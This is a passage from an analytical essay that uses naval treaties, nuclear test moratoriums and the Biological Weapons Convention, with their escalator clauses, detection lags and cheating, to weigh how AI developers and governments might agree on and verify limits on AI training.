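No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties also gave up their building programmes and, with a few agreed exceptions, could not start building a capital ship before November 1931. They had to make surplus ships useless for war within six months and finish disposing of them within 18. The tonnage totals limited how far the parties could match one another's fleets, and the limits on each ship made another *Dreadnought* much less likely.

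Japan gained more from this treaty than Germany would have gained from Churchill's proposed naval holiday. Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, saw that the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. A Japanese fleet with 60% of the American tonnage could therefore hope to defend its home waters against an enemy operating far from its own bases.

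The treaty had no inspectors. The parties had to tell one another when they began and finished each replacement ship, and how large it was. It also had no rule for answering a rival's build-up in peacetime. A party that felt threatened could ask for a conference or give two years' notice to end the treaty, which had to stay in force until at least the end of 1936.

### An escalator clause for outsiders

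The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and it didn't limit submarines at all. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, a naval history, describes how France and Japan used such gaps in the 1920s to make up for having fewer capital ships.

Britain, the United States and Japan closed much of this gap in London in April 1930. Their *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the building holiday for capital ships to the end of 1936 and limited each country's total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It allowed Japan about 60% of the American tonnage in cruisers with the largest guns, 70% in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and an equal share in submarines.

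France and Italy did not accept the new totals, so Britain could have been stuck at its limit while the French or Italian fleet grew. Article 21 addressed this with an escalator clause, a treaty term that lets parties exceed a limit, after giving notice, when a rival has exceeded it. Under Article 21, the rival was a country not bound by the limits.

1. Britain, the United States or Japan decides that new building by an outside power has materially affected its national security.
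2. It tells the other two how much it will add, in which classes of ship, and why. It can then start building without waiting for their approval.
3. The other two may make a proportionate increase in the same classes, and all three consult.

If Britain had added 15,000 tons of destroyers, a tenth of its allowance, because of French building, the United States could have added 15,000 tons and Japan 10,550. The totals would have risen without changing the ratios. The clause did not let members add tonnage in response to cheating by another member. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers it was due to scrap.

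### Notice before building

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Japan wanted the same upper limit on its fleet as Britain and the United States, and when they refused, it walked out of a new London conference in January 1936. According to an American statement reproduced by the digital library ibiblio, every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States refused to continue the old ratios.

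Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty that March. It limited each ship and required advance notice of construction, but did not limit total tonnage (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Each party had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year. It also had to send the details of each ship, including its displacement, dimensions, speed and guns, and could not lay the keel until four months after both the programme and the details had arrived. An important change to the design restarted the four-month wait.

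A country that sent its programme on 1 March and a ship's details on 1 April could therefore begin work at the end of July. Rivals had time to plan a reply before the ship existed. This wait was less of a burden on the builder than the waiting periods proposed for AI would be on a developer, because those would begin once the developer had a finished model it wanted to use.

The treaty also lowered the maximum gun size from 16 inches to 14, but only if the other Washington powers accepted the lower limit by April 1937. According to a telegram in the Office of the Historian's collection of American diplomatic papers, Britain was preparing in early 1937 to tell Japan that all the other main naval powers had agreed and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed. Japan refused the lower limit, and the maximum went back to 16 inches.

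Moving first put Britain at a disadvantage. It wanted new battleships by 1940, so it had to order their guns before the deadline, and it chose 14-inch ones. The United States waited and gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. A party that adopts the stricter version of a conditional rule before its rivals have answered may be unable to change course if they refuse.

The treaty's main escalator clause, Article 25, was slower than the one from 1930 and required more discussion.

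| Clause | Trigger | Wait | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21, 1930 | An outside power builds ships that a party considers a threat | None | The others may add a proportionate amount |
| Article 4, 1936 | A Washington power has not accepted 14-inch guns by the deadline | None | The limit becomes 16 inches for everyone |
| Article 25, 1936 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship above the limits | Three months of talks | Every party may exceed the limits, unless the talks produce another agreement |

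### From suspicion to a new limit

The other powers suspected Japan well before they acted. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Grew (1936), reported that naval attachés there thought Japan might build battleships of 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told him in confidence that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. According to Grew, the attachés thought such ships might make existing ones obsolete and give Japan "qualitative parity". Japan had failed to get an equal limit on numbers, so it might try for a capability jump instead.

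Japan began the first of these ships, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. On 5 February 1938 Britain, France and the United States formally asked Japan for assurances that it was staying within the treaty limits. A week later Japan refused to give them and rejected consultation on the size of ships and guns, as the British foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1938). *Details Refused*, a press report from Tokyo held by Papers Past, adds that Japan was willing to discuss limits on numbers first. Japan also objected that the request implied it was violating treaties it had never signed.

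In a telegram published by the Office of the Historian (1938), the US State Department told its London embassy on 8 March that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection" and that there was "no completely convincing evidence". The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938) reported that Britain and the United States relied on Japan's refusal to give assurances when they invoked the clause at the start of April.

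Their inference was reasonable. Grew had argued that if Japan planned to keep to smaller guns, it would gain by saying so, because the Americans could then do the same. But a navy can also refuse to answer questions out of habitual secrecy, and Japan's navy minister had said that publishing future plans would harm national defence. Japan's silence was good enough evidence for a limited response after three months of talks, but it would have been poor evidence for an attack.

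*The Times* saw "a bare possibility" that those three months would make the larger ships unnecessary, according to Papers Past's *Naval Expansion*. Japan did not change its position, so the talks were about how far the others would go. The United States wanted no upper limit on ships or guns. France wanted one because, according to another telegram from the Office of the Historian, it feared that countries in continental Europe would otherwise build more.

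The three governments settled on 45,000 tons and signed a protocol on 30 June. The 16-inch limit on guns remained. The head of the British navy, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted but was the lowest on which the three could agree. He also promised that Britain would not build above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped that other European powers would do the same (Hansard, 1938). According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, governments had to negotiate the increase, contrary to the common belief that the 1936 treaty raised the tonnage limit automatically.

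### What the builders hid

Japan built the *Yamato* and its sister ship, the *Musashi*, behind screens and recorded their 18.1-inch guns as 16-inch ones. Each ship displaced about 64,000 tons. In February 1938 a British member of Parliament asked about reports of 43,000-ton ships (Hansard, 1938), while *Time* gave a figure of 46,000. Both figures were more than a quarter too low. American intelligence officers did not have a good idea of the ships' size until early 1944, according to a history quoted by NavWeaps, and a prisoner confirmed it that September. The detection lag for the ships' actual size was therefore about six years. The lag was negative for the suspicion that Japan would build something too large, because that suspicion arose before the keel was laid.

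The *Yamato* broke no treaty, since Japan was no longer bound by one, but Germany broke limits it had agreed to. In a 1935 agreement with Britain, it promised to keep its fleet to 35% of British tonnage, and a 1937 agreement added limits on individual ships. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it displaced about 41,000. The battleship *Scharnhorst* exceeded its declared 26,000 tons by at least 5,000. These false figures hid breaches of the limits on individual ships and made the whole fleet look smaller than it was.

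Foreign observers could count Germany's battleships but could not measure their weight. Britain did not learn that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was over the weight limit until the damaged ship went into dock at Gibraltar in 1936. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, a thesis on American intelligence about Japan between the wars, similarly judges that American assessments of Japanese industry were highly accurate but that those of Japanese technology were flawed.

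### What held, and where the competition went

The main limit, on new battleships, lasted for a long time. In December 1922 Britain began two that the Washington treaty allowed. After that, Britain, the United States and Japan began no more until 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired, when Britain started another. France and Italy were each allowed to start about 70,000 tons before 1937, and France exceeded its allowance when it began the *Richelieu* in 1935.

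Battleships suited this kind of agreement because governments were glad to save the money and nobody could hide the start of a new ship for long. A secret battleship would have taken three or four years to complete, so rivals who discovered it after a year could have begun their own well before it was ready. Even once finished, one extra ship would have changed the balance only slightly, because from 1930 the three largest fleets had between nine and 15 capital ships each. In the terms of the repeated game, the detection lag was short compared with the time a cheater needed to win.

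Competition moved to whatever the treaties left out. The Washington treaty counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryujo* to be smaller. The 1930 treaty counted carriers of every size but exempted warships of up to 600 tons. Japan packed so many weapons into one class of small torpedo boats that one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934. Japan also gave its *Mogami*-class cruisers 6.1-inch guns to fit the limit for smaller cruisers, then replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaty expired.

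Some of the competition didn't involve ships. *Lying to Ourselves*, a military history article, describes how Japanese officers who resented the treaties concentrated on training, night fighting and naval aviation. The treaties had limited carriers but not land-based aircraft, and in December 1941 Japanese land-based aircraft sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*.

The ratios became hard to sustain because the same officers saw the lower Japanese limits as a humiliation. Led by Admiral Kato Kanji, they formed a "fleet" faction that opposed the navy's "treaty" faction. The ratio had reassured Kato Tomosaburo in 1922, but it became a political burden for his successors.

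### Whether the escalator clause worked

The case for Article 25 is that it kept the remaining parties together. Once Japan had begun building much larger battleships, Britain and the United States were unlikely to stay at 35,000 tons. Without the clause, they might have left the treaty, ending its limits on guns and its duty to give notice. Instead, they changed only the tonnage limit. Germany signed a similar protocol on the same day, and Britain planned others with the Soviet Union and Poland, as the American ambassador in London, Kennedy, reported. Italy joined the main protocol that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

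However, the new limit restrained very little, and the clause can be seen as giving legal form to a race that had already resumed. The United States used the full limit for its *Iowa* class, and Britain's next design was already near 40,000 tons. Congress had authorised a 20% larger navy in May, during the talks. Germany was exceeding even the old limit, and it renounced its agreement with Britain in April 1939. War began that September, 14 months after the protocol.

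The second verdict is more persuasive about the race as a whole. An escalator clause deters an outsider only if that outsider prefers a lower limit for everyone to the freedom to build, and Japan evidently did not. But the first verdict is right that the clause prevented a worse response. Britain, France and the United States could have answered Japan separately, and the European powers might then have raced one another because of ships that Japan had built for the Pacific.

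### How far AI resembles a battleship

There are few leading AI developers, and they depend on expensive equipment that outsiders can partly count. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), rules for AI development are relatively tractable to verify when that development needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Like the naval treaties, such rules would push competition elsewhere, for example into better algorithms or training runs just below the limit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says that arms control is harder to sustain when more actors have access to a technology. This is a bigger problem for AI than it was for battleships, which only a handful of countries could build, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

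An AI model is also harder to describe in advance than a warship. A naval architect knew a ship's size and guns before work began, so rivals could learn most of what they needed from four months' notice. AI developers don't know a model's abilities that early, which is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit computing power instead. Notice of a training run would let rivals learn its scale, but not what the model would be able to do.

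AI development also moves much faster than battleship construction did. Britain took almost four years to build HMS *King George V*, so four months' notice was about a twelfth of the building time. The same share of a six-month model generation would be 15 days, and the three months of talks under Article 25 would become 11 days. The naval powers took 18 months to get from Grew's warning to a new limit, in which time AI developers would produce three generations of models.

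Unlike a battleship, a new model may also be able to help build its successor. If so, a breach that goes unnoticed for a few months may do much more damage than a few extra ships would have done. Scrapping a model is also less reliable than scrapping a ship, because a developer could keep a secret copy.

An escalator clause for AI would therefore need to set the next limit before anyone invoked the clause. Suppose the American and Chinese governments capped the computing power for a single training run, and a developer in a third country exceeded the cap. The two governments could move to a higher cap they had already agreed on after a short notice period, and they could treat a refusal to answer questions as enough to start that period. OpenAI's policy on weakening its safeguards resembles a one-sided version of this, but it gives rivals no chance to talk the company out of the change.

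## What nuclear and biological arms restraint shows

From 1958 to 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty, each on the understanding that the others would too. This is closer to what AI developers are now trying than the naval powers' treaty limits are, because no developer can send inspectors to a rival.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

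At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little by halting and embarrassed the United States. The United States had its own reason to be interested in a freeze, which would have preserved the lead it expected to have. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a White House panel that expected American weapons to lead Soviet ones in nearly every weight class by the end of the year.

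In the summer of 1958, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to study how a test ban could be monitored. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried through more tests in September and October.

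The Soviet Union then tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said this released the United States from its offer, but it would still hold off testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests stopped. Eisenhower had let a first breach pass, like the more lenient participants in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, and as a result the moratorium lasted almost three years.

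The nuclear test moratorium became looser as the talks dragged on. Khrushchev promised in August 1959 that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. That December, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States would be "free to resume" testing from January 1960 but would announce any decision to test before resuming.

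France was not bound by the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet negotiators complained that a NATO member was improving its weapons while the Soviet Union held back. Because the moratorium had no equivalent of the naval escalator clause, the Soviet Union could not make a limited, agreed response to an outsider's tests and could only complain or resume its own.

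The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and cited the French tests among its reasons. The CIA (1961) judged that Berlin had almost certainly played a major role in the timing. The Soviet Union exploded more than 50 devices in little over two months, including the largest bomb ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States began testing underground again on 15 September and in the atmosphere the following April. According to the Arms Control Association, the four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record for a single year.

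### What each side had ready

No country can improvise a programme that large in a few days. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists on 10 July, seven weeks before the first explosion, that testing would resume that autumn, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov objected. Preparations were therefore under way while Soviet diplomats were still in Geneva. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961), American intelligence had noticed that the diplomats seemed to have lost interest in a treaty since early spring. It did not know whether the Soviet Union had also been testing secretly. A Russian list of Soviet tests published after the Cold War shows none during the moratorium.

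The United States had stretched the rules too. Eisenhower said openly that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue, but he did not say that scientists at Los Alamos would carry out about 35 tiny experiments with fissile material, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. The experiments, which remained secret for decades, were mainly about safety and were too small to count as tests by most definitions. If the Soviet government had discovered them, it might have considered them tests anyway.

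The detection lag hardly mattered in 1961, because the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing and foreign instruments picked up the first explosion within hours. The Soviet advantage came from the time the Americans needed to respond. The United States resumed underground tests in two weeks but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests, which were the only practical way to test the largest weapons.

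In the repeated game, the time a rival needs to start racing again adds to the detection lag. If the two total eight months, the highest tolerable monthly chance of a decisive win is about 8%, compared with 75% if they total half a month. A developer that has moved its staff and computers to other work may similarly need months to restart a training run after a rival breaks an agreement, and the longer the restart would take, the riskier it is for the developer to pause.

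### From Kennedy's halt to a treaty

Verification was the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States first wanted 20 inspections a year of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for eight to ten and was privately willing to consider five or six, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

The American demands rested partly on a mistake. After a series of tests in 1958, an Air Force office concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Burr and Montford write that the office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that its work was so secret that the error went undiscovered for several years. The desire for secrecy also explains some of the Soviet resistance. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak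 position". His concern is an example of the conflict between checking and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not do so either. The State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) mentions signs of Soviet atmospheric tests that June and warns that evidence of a violation would probably always be somewhat ambiguous unless the violation was flagrant. The Russian list of Soviet nuclear tests has none for 1963, so this was probably a false alarm, and resuming American tests in response would have ended the halt needlessly.

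Negotiators in Moscow then took only 12 days to agree on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections. Each side could watch for the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Any party could withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

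The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, attached conditions to their support. They were worried about a relaxed military effort and wanted the country ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly, according to the State Department's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* calls the conditions safeguards. There were four:

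- an aggressive programme of underground tests;
- well-staffed weapons laboratories;
- the facilities to restart atmospheric tests quickly;
- better means of detecting other countries' tests.

The Joint Chiefs kept reporting on these safeguards for years. According to a Department of Defense history, in a review covering the period up to September 1976 they rated readiness to test as adequate, but underground testing and the laboratories as only marginally adequate.

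The third safeguard shortened the American response time, so the Soviet Union would have gained less by repeating its surprise of 1961. It also helped Kennedy win over senators who distrusted Moscow, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Its drawback was that much of the competition continued. The United States carried out more than twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, almost all of them underground.

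Some of those tests, by both superpowers, broke the treaty, which forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The National Security Archive's *State Department Officials Pointed to Soviet "Technical Violations"* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared them public criticism. They tolerated leaks that gave neither an advantage, and the ban on deliberate atmospheric tests has held between them since.

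An AI agreement on the same pattern would cover only what rivals can observe from outside, such as released models or very large data centres. It would be easier to negotiate than one with inspectors, but companies could still race with models they kept in-house.

### Graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start this kind of reciprocity in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT, and meant it for rivals too suspicious to negotiate.

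1. A state announces a small concession in advance, says exactly when it will happen and explains that the aim is to reduce tension.
2. It invites its rival to respond in some way of the rival's choosing, but does not make the concession depend on this.
3. It carries out the concession on time and in a form the rival can check.
4. It continues with other small steps for a while, even if the rival has not answered.
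5. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps are larger. If the rival takes advantage, the state responds firmly, but only enough to restore the earlier position.

A state using GRIT keeps its main weapons throughout, so no single step puts it in serious danger. Suppose an AI developer delayed a training run by two weeks, let an outside evaluator confirm the delay and invited rivals to respond. If a rival postponed a release, the developer might wait four weeks the next time. If all the rivals sped up, the developer would have lost two weeks. GRIT allows more patience at the start than tit-for-tat, which calls for retaliation after the first refusal. It also requires an explicit invitation and something rivals can check, and Anthropic's six-week delay was weak on both.

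The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in a 1967 article, *The Kennedy Experiment*, that the events of 1963 were a real trial of such a method. Within days of Kennedy's speech, Khrushchev said he was stopping production of strategic bombers, and the treaty followed that summer. But neither side gave up much at the time, since the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and missiles were making bombers less important. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments, and they might well have reached an agreement without Kennedy's gesture.

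A later gesture failed. In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to follow, but the Reagan administration kept testing, partly because it wanted to develop new weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing after about 18 months. The UN's disarmament research institute includes this moratorium in a study of whether unilateral steps could revive arms control (UNIDIR, 2026). The institute argues that such steps are quicker and more flexible than treaties, but notes that they typically lack cooperative monitoring.

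### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical ones off its surface ships and attack submarines. He also ordered strategic bombers off alert. Crews at 11 bases taxied the bombers away the next morning. By that evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert, according to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2012).

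Gorbachev answered on 5 October, eight days after Bush. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* lists nuclear artillery shells among the weapons he promised to eliminate. He also matched Bush's changes to ships and bombers and suspended nuclear tests for a year. Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced further cuts on consecutive days the following January. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union had taken nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range weapons they signed in July 1991.

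*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest cut in so short a time in the country's history, although decisions outside the initiatives contributed to it. The Soviet total is much less certain. Estimates of the Soviet Union's short-range weapons in 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000, and neither side had a right to inspect or count what the other destroyed. American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some weapons it promised to eliminate.

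The cuts survived without verification because each government wanted to make them anyway. Bush feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons, as did Gorbachev's officials. According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus was a paramount concern in Moscow. Cheating, the equivalent of hunting hare in the earlier stag hunt, would have meant keeping weapons that both governments considered a danger to their owner.

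AI companies could make similar offers about practices that harm the company using them, such as giving poorly monitored agents access to the internet. Slowing capability research is different, because each company would gain a great deal by continuing while the others slowed.

### A convention without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers had told him that they added little to a nuclear arsenal. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

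The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme instead of ending it. About two years after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on plague, smallpox and anthrax under cover of pharmaceutical research. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

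The United States was suspicious and raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, but it had no proof of the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Leningrad institute, was the first senior insider to describe it, after defecting to Britain in October 1989. The programme's true scale therefore went undetected for about 14 years after the convention took effect. Yeltsin acknowledged the breach in 1992.

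Reciprocity gave the Soviet Union little reason to comply. The United States could not respond to a breach it could not prove, and it did not want to rebuild weapons it considered nearly useless. Without inspections, some Soviet scientists also believed that the United States was cheating, although it had kept its word. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, said he had assumed there was an American programme until he visited former weapons sites in the United States.

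Secret AI research resembles a secret bioweapons programme more closely than a nuclear explosion. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, just as a data centre can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. The most useful warnings about Biopreparat came from an accident and a defector, which supports Baker and colleagues' case for relying on whistleblowers as well as technical monitoring. But those warnings came late, even though the programme had thousands of potential witnesses.

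### Seventeen days in May 1998

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and did not test another for 24 years, while Pakistan built the means to make a bomb but did not test one. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at India's test site, and diplomatic pressure helped stop them. India hid its work better the next time, and the CIA gave no warning before India exploded three devices on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May.

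The United States offered Pakistan aid and weapons if it did not test a nuclear device, and threatened sanctions if it did. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was under intense pressure at home to test. On 28 May 1998, 17 days after India began its tests that year, Pakistan announced five of its own. It announced a sixth on 30 May, which matched India's total including its 1974 test.

Pakistan had dug its test tunnels years earlier and had tested bomb components without a nuclear explosion in the 1980s, so it was already able to respond when India's tests set the timing. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2, 23 days after Gemini 3, probably followed a similar pattern. Outsiders who want to keep a rival from matching a jump have to make their offer before the jump, because a prepared rival can respond before the outsiders agree on what to offer.

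Both countries announced moratoriums soon afterwards, and neither has tested since. Each had shown that it had a working weapon, so it had much less to gain from testing again. An AI company that has matched its rival has no comparable stopping point, because the next model can always be better.

### Nuclear limits in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to stay within the limits, so for the treaty's last three years each side relied largely on the other's word and its own intelligence gathering. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin offered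 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, and that Trump never committed to this.

Trump wants a nuclear arms treaty that includes China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts the American and Russian arsenals at about 4,000 warheads each and projects that China will have about 1,000 by 2030. China says it should not have to accept limits while its arsenal is much smaller. Japan raised the same objection in the 1930s, and a Chinese AI developer that trails its rivals might raise it too.

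Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By the end of that period, a source was telling the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue. Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen on 19 November that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

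The informal halt to nuclear testing has lasted much longer. The United States last tested in 1992, Russia has not tested since the Soviet Union's last test in 1990, and China stopped in 1996. A treaty banning all tests has never taken effect because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Even so, Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, told the UN in 2026 that countries had conducted fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945.

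That halt now looks less secure. In October 2025, Trump ordered American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that later statements by his officials did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and gain a chance to catch up. A freeze on testing favours the country that already knows the most, as it did in 1958.

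In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller warned that a country could muffle an underground nuclear test. The United States now accuses China of doing this, which China denies. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect. Monitors can probably detect any explosion above one kiloton, so the dispute concerns smaller ones. Governments still disagree about hidden tests after almost 70 years of seismology, so they should expect similar disputes over hidden AI training runs.

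### The cases side by side

| Case | Detection lag | Ability to resume | Verification | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Hours for large tests; unknown for small underground ones | United States: two weeks underground, eight months in the atmosphere | Each side's own instruments | 34 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Hours or days | The United States kept atmospheric testing ready for decades | Each side's own instruments | 63 years so far |
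| Cuts of 1991 | Unknown | Slow for destroyed warheads, faster for stored ones | None | Most cuts have lasted; Russian compliance is disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About 14 years | The United States had destroyed its stock | None | The Soviet Union never stopped |
| India and Pakistan | Hours for the tests; American intelligence missed India's preparations | Pakistan: 17 days | Foreign satellites and seismometers | 24 years after India's first test |
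| New START, 2011–26 | Longer once inspections stopped | Both could load stored warheads onto existing missiles | Inspections until 2020 | 15 years |
| Halt to testing since the 1990s | Hours above one kiloton | Months or longer for the United States | Global network of sensors | About 30 years |

The longest-lasting cases of restraint had fast detection, but so did two that broke down. Each side could see the other's large tests during the 1958 moratorium, but it collapsed because the Soviet Union thought it would gain more by testing than by waiting. Readiness to resume testing is even less consistently linked to lasting restraint. It helped Kennedy win support for the 1963 treaty, but the present halt has lasted even though American test sites would need a long time to prepare. Computer simulation has reduced what established nuclear powers can learn from a test, so a cheater would gain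 less. AI developers have no similar substitute for building a more capable model.

Seven cases are too few to separate these causes, and they are not a representative sample because they are famous, most involve the same two countries, and their outcomes are known. Governments also tend to sign agreements that they already expect to keep or that cover weapons they can monitor. The survival of those agreements is therefore weak evidence of how well restraint would hold where cheating is easy and could bring a large advantage.

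*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tries to account for the fact that countries uninterested in nuclear weapons were more likely to join. It still finds that members were less likely to pursue them. But the treaty has international inspectors, and most of its members were never in a race with one another. The study is therefore better evidence for monitored promises than for restraint between close rivals who can judge each other only by their conduct.
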